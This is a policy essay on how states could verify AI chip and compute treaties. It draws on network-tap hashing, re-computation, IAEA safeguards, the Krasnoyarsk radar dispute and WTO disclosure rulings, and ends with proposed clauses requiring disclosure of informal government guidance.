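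A network tap instead records the data that enters and leaves. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one that turns each piece of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal it. The operator keeps the data and the inspector keeps the hashes. A check would then work as follows:

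1. The operator declares what its chips did.
2. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and continue to monitor.
4. Computers there confirm that the data fits the hashes, and run the declared computation again.
5. The inspector learns whether the results match, but never sees the model or the data.

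The inspector can check a random sample instead of every record. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, the chance that *k* samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 3,200 samples, the inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in 1,000, however much data passed through the tap. If the operator misreported only one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

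Re-running a computation to check it is difficult because two chips can round numbers slightly differently. These differences can accumulate during training and produce a different model, as Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hawkeye*. Their method reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead proposes accepting results that agree within a tolerance, which is simpler but could let a cheat make small changes undetected. *ReplayAudit* (2026) saves computation by re-running only selected stretches of a training run. All three deal with customers or auditors checking a service provider, which is a less formidable opponent than a state.

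Engineers have begun to test these ideas together. In mid-2026, the hardware company Amodo was building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that another company, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack verification equipment on racks of H100 servers and publish the results, including failures. These projects involve a few racks, whereas the data centres that matter most hold tens of thousands of chips.

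China and the United States would both have to trust the equipment, but much of this work has been done in the West. After a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, Cankaya wrote in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a Chinese research community working on AI treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent". That may be starting to change, as the paper by Shih and colleagues has Chinese co-authors. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also argues for tamper-evident records of what AI models do, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

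An employee could report a hidden building, a false log or a rigged recording without any of this equipment, and is the only source here who could tell Southland what the ministry said on the telephone. But Baker and colleagues warn that the results of whistleblowing depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If only one manager took the ministry's call, there may be nobody else to report it.

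### Which promises depend on domestic rules

Better counting helps only with promises about things that inspectors can count. The ranking below assumes that foreign inspectors do the checking themselves.

| Promise | Dependence on domestic rules | What a check of the hardware would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| At most 500,000 advanced chips | Low | Which chips count, and whether to include those held abroad |
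| No training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Low | Whether several smaller runs are really one |
| Inspectors may visit any large data centre | Medium | Why a visit was late or incomplete |
| "Our firms will not sell to X" | High | Who is behind a buyer, who rents the chips, and what the firms may lawfully do |
| "Developers must pass safety tests" | High | Who sets the pass mark, and what happens after a failure |
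| "Licences will be granted fairly" | Very high | Almost everything |

A chip cap depends little on domestic rules because the state promises to stay under a set number of chips. If Northland's officials later drop the limit they set by telephone, Southland can find out by counting the chips again.

Inspectors checking a promise not to sell chips to X could show that something had gone wrong if they found chips on X's premises. They would learn much less from an empty building, because X might rent chips elsewhere. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee that questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, said the committee had seen reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To judge whether such rentals broke the promise, Southland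 would need to know whether Northland's rules treat renting as selling, and whether officials had privately told firms that renting was acceptable.

Safety-test commitments can be only partly verified without knowing the rules. Computers in a neutral data centre could test a model and confirm its score without revealing the model. However, a promise that developers *must* pass also covers what the government does when a developer fails. Officials could privately lower the pass mark, or tell a favoured developer that it need not wait for the result. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and China rely on developers' own reports, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

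Negotiators can reduce this dependence by rewriting the promise. "Developers must pass safety tests" could become "no listed data centre will run a model that scores above 20 on test Z", with an agreed version of the test. Inspectors could then compare the models in use with a list of scores, without needing to know what Northland's regulator told anyone. The new promise is narrower because it covers only the listed data centres and one test, which developers may learn to beat. "Licences will be granted fairly" is much harder to rewrite, because fairness depends on how officials treat one applicant compared with another. A promise to approve a fixed number of chips would be easier to check, but it would no longer require officials to treat applicants fairly.

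Even a low-ranked promise comes to depend on domestic rules if each state does its own counting. If the treaty leaves inspections to Northland's industry ministry, which reports a total every year, Southland must trust that the ministry inspected every operator and did not privately agree to overlook some. Koopmanschap and Barten assumed that the technical measures were in place and did not examine how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing the agreement at home.

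### How guidance can obstruct a count

Officials can use informal requests to weaken the verification techniques themselves. Suppose a Northland official telephones the data-centre operators and calls location software a security risk. No law forbids the software, but none of the operators installs it. When Southland asks why, they mention cost and the safety of their customers' data. Southland can no longer check where the chips are, and it must again guess whether companies made their own choice or followed an instruction.

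Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against putting tracking features in its chips, according to Vietnam Star. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company over alleged security weaknesses in the H20. These concerns may be sincere. Fleet Intelligence uses data from customers' servers as well as signal delays, as EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and a government could reasonably worry about giving a foreign company that information. If the Chip Security Act passes, a Chinese buyer could face an American law that requires location checks and a Chinese official who discourages them.

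Guidance could also affect what foreign inspectors hear. An official might suggest that operators send their answers to the ministry first. The answers would arrive late and sound alike, yet each operator could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it to withhold anything. Employees would also have reason to say less in interviews if they knew the ministry would see their answers.

Sensors are vulnerable while inspectors are setting them up. Kimpson's detector compares measurements with earlier recordings of permitted work. When he added 18 five-second stretches of training, 90 seconds in all, to the recordings that set its alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it that way might not notice the problem. An official who wanted to disable the detector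 would need to advise an operator only once, before inspectors began recording.

A treaty can deal with some of this by making each state responsible for access, whatever the reason for a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, or treat the refusal itself as a breach. Northland could promise that at least 95 per cent of its declared chips would respond to a monthly location check, with the other 5 per cent allowing for repairs and faulty software. If only 60 per cent responded, Southland would not have to prove that anyone had telephoned the operators. But if Northland declared 100,000 chips, the allowance would cover 5,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Inspectors would therefore still need the right to visit the chips that did not respond.

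## How arms control checks what states do as well as what they declare

Inspectors who visit chips that failed a location check are testing an existing declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has had a harder task since the early 1990s because it must also find out whether a state has undeclared nuclear material. To do this, it looks for patterns in evidence from many sources, much as Southland would when trying to infer an unpublished rule on chips.

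### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness at declared sites, but to find an undeclared one they need a reason to look elsewhere and the right to go there.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks called safeguards. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the standard agreement always covered undeclared material. In 1970–71, its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state had reported. But for the next 20 years, inspectors mainly checked declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time.

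That approach failed in Iraq, which was found in 1991 to have a secret nuclear weapons programme even though it had accepted safeguards. Hans Blix, then the Agency's director general, later compared the old method to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it was easier there. Between 1991 and 1993, the Agency's member states confirmed in several decisions that it should check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

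North Korea submitted its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in May 1992 and said it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. The composition of plutonium depends partly on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so a sample can contradict an operator's records. By July, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel were inconsistent with one another.

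The IAEA said in a statement on the case that inconsistencies in a first declaration are common and usually cleared up, but some major ones remained in North Korea's. The Agency suspected that North Korea had stored nuclear waste at two undeclared sites. In September 1992 its officials saw a one-storey building at one of them, and later information suggested that the building also had an underground level. North Korea refused further access, saying that both sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also objected to the Agency's use of information from a third party.

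In February 1993 the Agency formally requested a special inspection, which can go beyond the places that inspectors routinely visit. North Korea announced in March that it was leaving the treaty, and on 1 April the Agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

North Korea breached its obligations by refusing access, which the Agency could prove from letters and telexes without knowing what was under the floor. The board did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium. The Agency could not tell whether any was missing, or whether the amount would be grams or kilograms.

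### Judging a country as a whole

Safeguards still begin with accounting. Each state records the nuclear material at its facilities in a national system and reports the totals to the Agency. Inspectors check the records against their own measurements and draw up a material balance, as Westland's treaty partners did for chips.

To look for undeclared activity, the Agency also relies on the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. It gives inspectors wider access to information and places. UNIDIR (2020), a UN research institute, explains that if a state has a protocol in force, the Agency can reach what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

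Since the 1990s the IAEA has also moved from judging each facility separately to judging a country's whole nuclear programme. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes this state-level approach. Analysts first work out how a state could obtain material for a weapon, for example by diverting declared fuel or building a secret plant. They then choose inspections and other checks that would detect a state using each route. For each country, a group of specialists compares the state's declarations with inspection results, public sources and information from third parties, and asks the state about anything that doesn't fit. The Agency reports a conclusion every year.

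In a hypothetical case, a country says it does not extract plutonium, while its scientists publish papers on plutonium chemistry, a state company imports corrosion-resistant tanks, and satellite images show a new building with unusually thick walls. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but together they give the Agency good reason to ask about the building.

The approach can also reduce inspections. Rockwood explains that if the Agency is satisfied that a country has no undeclared plant for extracting plutonium, it could visit some power reactors once a year instead of four times. By 2014 the Agency had tailored its checks in this way for 53 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion.

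### Russia's objections

In 2012 Russia began to challenge the state-level approach. This surprised Rockwood, because Russia had supported earlier efforts to strengthen safeguards and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive agreement of its own. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) also listed Argentina and Brazil among the states in dispute with the Agency.

In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), Berdennikov explained that the amount of inspection under the old system depended on the type of facility and the quantity of material, so states with the same kind of agreement and similar facilities faced similar checks. He argued that once officials could adjust the checks for each country, they might use this power to reward political loyalty or put pressure on disfavoured states.

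The IAEA replied that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and would base differences only on six technical factors. But two of these factors are how well a state cooperates and the Agency's experience of working there. Berdennikov called both subjective, and the Agency's assurance that it would assess them objectively does not fully answer him. The Agency could have based part of the assessment on things outsiders can check, such as how many days inspectors waited for access.

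The use of intelligence was harder to settle. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that Russia in particular had questioned whether third-party information would bias safeguards. Berdennikov accepted that the Agency could use all relevant information, but he wanted it to disclose where outside information came from and defend that information's credibility before the board. Otherwise, he said, a government could plant false allegations or use inspectors to check what its spies had told it.

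The Agency said that it reviewed such information rigorously, and that the overwhelming majority of its information came from states themselves and its own work. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, said in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that governments that supply intelligence often insist on anonymity and that the Agency cannot independently verify what they provide. It can use the material to ask questions, but needs other evidence before going further. Russia's proposal would make forgeries easier to expose, but it would probably also stop governments from sharing genuine intelligence that could identify their sources.

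An article in *Russia in Global Affairs* claims that third-party information was the basis for almost all the IAEA board's findings of non-compliance. That is misleading for North Korea, where the Agency's own samples raised the doubts and outside information became important in deciding where to look. In 1992, Romania's new government reported its predecessor's non-compliance.

Some states also argued that the Agency could never prove that a state had no secret activity. Blix had already conceded that no system could give absolute assurance. Rockwood answers that inspectors can search for signs of secret activity and become more confident when they find none, as they correctly did in Iraq in 2003. Berdennikov accepted that the Agency could assess such signs even in a state without an Additional Protocol, but he did not want an "endless quest". He thought officials should take the matter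 to the board if the state's explanation was unsatisfactory. In September 2014 member states agreed by consensus that the Agency had to consult each state closely about the approach tailored to it.

Southland would face the same objections if it inferred a secret limit from Northland's chip purchases. Its inference would also be more ambitious than the Agency's, because it would be trying to establish what officials had told firms to do. The Agency says that its analysis of routes to a weapon involves no judgement about a state's intentions. Southland's position would be stronger if it treated the pattern of purchases as a reason to question Northland or request a visit, and if the two states had agreed beforehand which evidence would justify that.

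### Counting laws

Some treaties also require states to pass domestic laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to prohibit its people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids, with criminal penalties for violations. Members must also set up a national authority and tell the treaty organisation about their "legislative and administrative measures". A similar duty in a compute treaty would require Northland's ministry to put the limit into law, where Southland could read it, rather than rely on five telephone calls alone.

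But outsiders can read a law easily and still learn little about what officials do. The UN Security Council ran into this problem with resolution 1540, which it adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. States must pass laws against acquiring or transferring such weapons and report on their progress, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. A committee records each country's measures in a standard table called a matrix.

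The committee's 2022 review put worldwide implementation at 56 per cent. According to the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years*, this figure is the share of the matrix's fields that countries had filled. It does not show how thorough or effective the measures are. If the matrix had a field for limits on AI chips, a state could fill it with a law that nobody enforced, while Northland, whose officials were actually limiting purchases through phone calls, might have to leave it blank.

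The committee is now updating the matrices for another review in 2027. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that officials at a forum in Manila in March repeatedly said that control lists and licensing procedures alone could no longer show whether export controls worked. They said that how well countries carried out the controls mattered equally. Assessing this would take much more work, and the committee's expert group has vacancies.

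### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

When one state sees another do something that a treaty may forbid, it needs somewhere to ask about it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, created a Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose. Officials from both sides met there in private at least twice a year, but the commission could not rule on who was right.

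Raising concerns with the other government often worked well. American officials once suspected that the Soviet Union was building forbidden missile silos. The Soviet side said they were command centres and eventually laid out pieces of them for American satellites to see. In another case, the United States saw an air-defence radar operating during missile-defence tests and feared that it was being tested for a forbidden role. The activity stopped soon after American officials raised it. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition of such tests, which both could read but kept secret from the public.

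The Krasnoyarsk case took much longer. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because large radars in the interior might help run a nationwide defence. It did not limit radars for tracking objects in space. In July 1983 American intelligence detected a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

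The American commissioner, Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that the Siberian radar violated the ABM Treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. American officials found this hard to believe because the radar resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and would fill a gap in their coverage.

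Moscow also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain, and in 1985 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if Washington gave those up. It let American congressmen visit in September 1987 and announced a halt to construction the next month. That November, Lev Zaikov, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and four other senior officials proposed further bargains in a memo titled *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

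The United States insisted that the radar come down. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it threatened to declare a material breach, which can entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty. It also refused to conclude new agreements on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1988 talks records a Soviet negotiator saying that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar.

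Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and in September 1989 his government agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" and that the leadership had known this for some time, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. The dispute had lasted six years, although the evidence was an enormous building that satellites could photograph.

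American officials were right about the breach, but many critics of Moscow apparently mistook it for preparation to fight a nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) cites two former Soviet experts who said the site was chosen because of cost, since building at a permitted site in the far north would have been extremely difficult. The congressional visitors had found a shoddy building with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast, which also suggests that it was not meant to direct a battle.

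### When silence changes a promise

A state that sees questionable conduct and says nothing may weaken its legal case against that conduct. Under international law, a treaty's meaning can depend partly on subsequent practice, which is conduct in applying the treaty that shows the parties agree on what it means. Under the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), practice carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated, and one party's silence can count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction".

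Suppose Northland's firms own 95,000 chips at home and 30,000 in data centres abroad. Every year Northland reports both figures to Southland but counts only the chips at home towards its cap of 100,000. If Southland does not object for five years, Northland can plausibly argue that both sides understood the cap to exclude chips abroad.

Northland would have a much weaker argument if its officials had privately told firms to move the 30,000 chips abroad and never reported them. The parties must be aware of an interpretation before they can accept it, so secret guidance can't establish one. The case would be less clear if a newspaper had reported the guidance based on anonymous sources. Northland could say that Southland should have asked about it, and Southland could say that the report was too uncertain to require a response.

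The firms' own decisions do not count as subsequent practice, though they may help to show what the state was doing. A temporary practical arrangement does not count as an interpretation. Southland could agree to ignore the foreign data centres for a year, while both sides improved their records, without accepting that the centres were outside the cap.

Southland can protect itself by objecting in writing. The United States did this in its 1988 statement on Krasnoyarsk, declaring that nothing at the treaty review should be read as reducing its rights. Russia was in a weaker position in the 1990s, when it negotiated with Washington over which defences against shorter-range missiles the ABM Treaty allowed. A Pentagon review in 1993 had found that testing one American system, THAAD, would not comply with the treaty. In 1995 the United States declared THAAD compliant and tested it while the talks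 continued. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, argues that Russia could have filed a formal complaint if it had not been involved in those talks.

### Nuclear verification in 2026

The nuclear agreements that serve as models for compute agreements are in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, combined numerical caps with inspections, data exchanges and notifications. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. FAS's *The Aftermath* recounts that Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data in 2023, and that the United States responded in kind.

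Russia said it would still respect the caps until the treaty expired. For those three years the commitment to the caps remained, but most of the cooperative checks were gone, and each side had to rely largely on satellites and other national technical means. These work reasonably well for missile silos and submarines but would be much less useful for a chip cap, because satellites can't count the chips inside a building.

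New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that this left the US and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades, and that there were no active negotiations to replace them. The association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump had declined a Russian offer to keep the main limits for another year and wanted talks that included China.

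IAEA safeguards continue, but they too depend on access. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Later that year, the IAEA said it could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

### What carries over to chips

Arms control already covers privately owned facilities. Inspectors visit commercial nuclear and chemical plants, and governments require the owners to keep records. Northland could set up a national register of chips in the same way. But if its officials ran the register through informal requests, Southland might see the totals without knowing which chips the officials had told firms to leave out.

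Other differences between nuclear material and chips matter more.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mines and nuclear plants in many countries | A few manufacturers |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb | Often thousands of chips, or fewer over a longer period |
| Evidence of past use | Samples can reveal it | Usually none unless somebody recorded the work |
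| Change of use | Usually needs special plants or equipment | Can take only new software |

Because the supply of chips is concentrated, inspectors can check at the factory whether a state's declaration is complete more easily than they can for uranium. Once chips leave the factory, their past use is harder to verify than past nuclear work. A plutonium sample exposed North Korea's false account of work it had done two years earlier. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month could be answering ordinary requests today, and an inspector who removed it from the server would learn nothing about the training. The sensors and network taps that researchers are testing would have to be in place before the training began.

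A state-level approach could still help Southland decide where to look. Southland could list the ways Northland might exceed its cap, such as smuggling, hidden data centres and false reports of scrapped chips, and concentrate on the most likely ones. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence to show the broad shape of a country's investment in chips and power, but not the details of its computing. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This would make it harder for a state to refuse inspectors on military grounds, as North Korea did.

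None of these methods would show what an official told firms. Krasnoyarsk had a building to photograph, and North Korea had an underground level that inspectors could ask to enter, but a telephone call leaves no site to inspect. Southland could ask for a record of the call, but Northland may never have made one unless the agreement required it.

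## Duties to disclose guidance and licensing decisions

A compute agreement could oblige Northland to record its officials' calls to chip buyers and show the record to Southland. The record would be useful even if Southland's inspectors could find every chip, because a count only shows how many chips there are that day, and officials can withdraw their guidance to buyers overnight.

Suppose Northland's five operators hold 18,000 chips each. Inspectors count 90,000, which is below the cap of 100,000. The next morning the official phones the operators again and tells them that the limit of 20,000 chips each no longer applies. Each operator takes delivery of 10,000 chips that a distributor had in stock, and Northland now has 140,000. If Southland counts once a quarter, it may not find out for almost three months. The 50,000 extra chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days.

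If Southland had known that only a request "for the time being" was holding the number down, it would have had some warning and could have counted more often or pressed for a firmer limit.

Guidance on real chips has also changed quickly. The United States reversed its policy on the H20 within about three months in 2025, and China reportedly went from stopping H200s at customs in January 2026 to setting allowances for them by summer.

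In the dispute over Chinese patent injunctions, Australia (2023) told the panel that without adequate information about one another's laws and policies, WTO members can't be confident that others are meeting their obligations. The 2020 "Phase One" trade agreement between the United States and China contained no Chinese commitment to deeper transparency on intellectual property, and China IPR's *Implications of the Recent WTO Ruling on China's SEP Practices* (2025) argues that nobody could adequately monitor its enforcement as a result. If officials choose which court cases to publish, a foreign government that studies the published ones may get a flattering picture.

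### Is a published law any safer?

A sceptic could reply that published law offers little more protection. Parliaments repeal laws, and officials stop enforcing them. American export rules sometimes take effect on the day the government publishes them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not rescind most of its text until November 2026.

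These are serious weaknesses, but outsiders could at least see what was happening. A new rule or a repeal has a date and a text, and the department publicly announced its decision on the Diffusion Rule. But Northland's official can withdraw a request to five operators in five short private calls. Competitors, judges and opposition politicians can also challenge a government that ignores its published law, but they can't hold it to a rule they have never seen.

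Southland therefore learns from publication that a rule has changed, but it gets advance warning only if the government must also wait before the change takes effect.

### Publication and licensing in trade law

GATT Article X requires members to promptly publish their trade laws, regulations, court decisions and administrative rulings "of general application" so that governments and traders can learn of them. Its second paragraph forbids members to enforce certain new burdens on imports, such as higher duties or stricter requirements, before officially publishing them. That paragraph would not help Southland much with a cap on chips, because Southland fears that Northland will quietly make importing easier, not harder.

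The EEC invoked Article X in its complaint about Japan's chip monitoring. The 1988 GATT panel saw no need to decide whether Japan should have published its export measures, because it had already found that they broke another rule and Japan therefore had to remove them or bring them into line. The panel also found that MITI's efforts to promote foreign chips included no requirement, restriction or prohibition that Article X obliged Japan to publish.

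The panel's reason for avoiding the question would not apply to a chip cap. Guidance that keeps firms below a cap is probably lawful, and Southland would want it to continue and would ask only to read it.

The WTO's Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures requires members to publish their licensing procedures, where practicable 21 days before they take effect. Officials have at most ten working days to issue an automatic licence. For other licences they normally have 30 days, or 60 if they consider all the applications together. If they refuse an application, they must give the reasons on request, and the applicant can appeal. Other members with an interest in the trade can also ask for information about recently granted licences. But the agreement covers only imports, so it doesn't help American companies waiting for China to license yttrium exports.

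China accepted a stricter duty when it joined the WTO in 2001, promising to enforce only trade measures that it had published and made readily available to other members, companies and individuals. It also agreed to set up an enquiry point that would generally answer questions within 30 days, or within 45 in exceptional cases.

Read literally, this promise would bar Chinese customs officers from turning back H200s on unpublished orders, unless a security exception applied. It less clearly covers a meeting where officials advise a company not to buy the chip, because officials have nothing to enforce if the company takes the advice.

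### The questions China did not answer

The patent dispute, in which the EU proved that China had an unwritten policy on court injunctions, also involved the duty to disclose. Article 63 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to publish laws, regulations and final court decisions "of general application" in that field. Each member must also "be prepared to supply" such information when another member asks for it in writing.

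The EU sent China a request under this article in July 2021. The EU asked about four patent cases, only one of which it had found in China's official database of judgments, according to China IPR's *EU Files Request at WTO for Chinese Disclosure of SEP Cases and Practices* (2021). China replied two months later, in one page, that TRIPS did not oblige it to respond.

China IPR's *China Responds to EU Article 63 Request* (2021) traces this position back to January 2006. The United States, Japan and Switzerland had used the same article in October 2005 to ask for details of Chinese enforcement cases (Intellectual Property Watch, *USTR clarifies demand for details on China's IPR enforcement cases*, 2006). China replied that TRIPS gave members a right to ask but mentioned no duty to comply, a reading that would make the right almost worthless.

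The panel rejected China's position in February 2025 and, in conclusions the WTO circulated in April, found two breaches of Article 63. China had failed to publish the decision in Xiaomi v. InterDigital, and it had not been prepared to answer the EU's fifth question. That question apparently concerned "adjudication guidelines". The European Union's *Request for Information Pursuant to Article 63.3 of the TRIPS Agreement* noted that China's Supreme People's Court had published these guidelines, based on one of the cases, and asked for clarification of their status. China did not appeal the finding on the fifth question, so it became part of the final award.

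China appealed over the unpublished decision, arguing that a court decision is of general application only if it compels other courts to follow its reasoning, and that the cases its courts label "typical" do not. In their July 2025 award, the arbitrators replied that under that test, members could decide how much they had to publish by choosing what to call their decisions. They looked at the decision's content and at how other courts were likely to use it. The decision, by a court in Wuhan, was the first in China to bar a patent owner from seeking injunctions anywhere in the world, and the provincial high court had then promoted the case as a "useful practice". China did not have to publish two other injunction decisions, because the panel found that they set no new principles for later cases.

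In the film case, the panel accepted that a ruling about one company could be of general application if it set criteria for later cases, but the United States failed to show that Japan had left any such ruling unpublished. By the panel's reasoning, the first call, in which a Northland official sets the figure of 20,000, resembles a rule more closely than the four calls that repeat it. But a request for cooperation may not be a "ruling" under Article X, and Article 63 applies only to intellectual property.

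The blog China IPR, which wants China to publish more, called the arbitrators' approach too flexible and said it risked stretching a vague obligation. It also criticised the United States for arguing in this case for a narrower duty to publish, after more than 30 years of urging China to be more open. A broad duty could be awkward for Washington if it were extended from patents to export controls, since the Commerce Department regulates chip companies partly through unpublished letters.

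The final ruling came four years after the EU's questions, by which time all five disputed injunctions had expired. The panel did not decide whether a member must hand over a particular judgment on request, because that claim fell outside the case it had been set up to hear. *EU request for consultations* (2025), which opened a later dispute, raises the question again about a Chongqing court's judgment that the EU had requested in December 2023.

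### What a state can still withhold

GATT and TRIPS both let a member withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". A separate exception, for security measures such as trade bans, applies only in listed circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could check whether those circumstances existed. The exception for information has no such list, so a panel could check little except perhaps whether the state was acting in good faith.

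In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained to GATT's members about American export licensing controls. The US representative replied that naming the commodities his country considered most strategic would be contrary to its security, and the members rejected the complaint. The United States or China could give the same reply today about an instruction on AI chips, since both treat the chips as a security matter.

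Both agreements also protect confidential information whose disclosure would harm companies' legitimate commercial interests. A letter about chips might reveal a company's customers, their orders and the specifications of its next product. That is a good reason to keep the letter from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from another government that has promised secrecy. In 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union shared a definition of missile-defence tests that neither made public.

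Officials can avoid a duty to disclose letters by giving guidance over the telephone. A treaty that covered only documents would not constrain states that already do this, and would encourage others to stop writing letters.

### A model set of clauses

The author assembled the following clauses from precedents in trade law, arms control and administrative law. No government appears to have proposed them as a set.

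1. **Definition.** A measure is any act or omission by a party's officials, binding or not, written or spoken, that could reasonably be expected to change how many covered chips a firm buys, holds, moves or uses.
2. **Register.** Within two working days, officials enter every instruction or request to a firm in a confidential register that the other party can read. Firms keep a matching record. Officials may not penalise a firm for ignoring a request that is missing from the register.
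3. **Right to ask.** Each party answers the other's written questions about measures within 30 days. If it does not, the other may presume that the measure it asked about exists.
4. **Time limits.** Officials decide every licence application within 30 days and give written reasons for a refusal. An application without a decision counts as refused.
5. **Testimony.** Firms and their employees may report a measure to a neutral office without penalty.
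6. **Notice.** Each party gives the other 60 days' confidential notice before it introduces, relaxes or withdraws a measure.

The definition follows the 1988 chip panel, which did not treat the legal status of Japan's requests as decisive. Australia (2025) argued more broadly to the arbitrators in the patent dispute that a government can challenge "any act or omission attributable to a WTO Member", whether or not it is legally binding. The words "could reasonably be expected" cover a regulator's pointed question about a purchase but exclude a routine statistical survey.

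The register could fill up with trivial contacts. To prevent this, the parties could exempt measures that affect fewer than 1,000 chips at a firm over a year. They would need to use a yearly total, because an official could otherwise stay under the threshold by discussing 900 chips at a time, much as some Japanese exporters split their contracts to avoid licensing in the 1980s.

The deadline of two working days comes from the American rule on confirming oral notices to exporters. Each entry would give the date, the official, a code number for the firm, the type of chip, and the official's request and how long it was meant to last. Australia argued in the patent dispute that summaries of court decisions were not enough. Summaries of calls are not enough either, because "advice on procurement" could describe almost any call.

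The second set of records, kept by firms, can expose omissions in the ministry's register, just as an importing country's customs data can expose errors in the exporting country's figures. If an operator's record contains a letter that the register lacks, Southland can ask about that letter. A party could black out passages on security grounds, but it would still have to enter the date and the number of chips affected, so the other side could see how often it was withholding information.

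The right to ask builds on Article 63 and on China's enquiry point, and adds a penalty for silence. How strongly silence suggests a hidden instruction depends on how the state usually behaves. Suppose Northland fails to answer 80 per cent of questions about instructions that exist and 20 per cent of questions about instructions that do not. Silence is then four times as likely if the instruction exists, so if Southland began with even odds, it should now be 80 per cent confident that it does. But if Northland ignores 90 per cent of questions whether or not the instruction exists, its silence is not evidence either way, and the presumption serves only to give Northland a reason to answer. Southland might also send a thousand questions in the hope that some would go unanswered, so the agreement should limit how many it can have open at once.

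The time limits adapt the 30-day limit in the WTO's import licensing rules and extend it to exports. The clause treats silence as a refusal because automatic approval could let in chips that break a cap, and because a firm can appeal against a refusal. Officials could extend the deadline by repeatedly calling an application incomplete, and missing information contributed to Japan's licence delays in 1987, so officials should be allowed to request further papers only once.

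The neutral office would read firms' evidence and describe it without handing over documents that identify the source, as a Geneva notary did in the Argentine case. A report would entitle Southland to ask a question or request an extra count, but it would not prove a breach, since a firm might blame the ministry for its own commercial decision.

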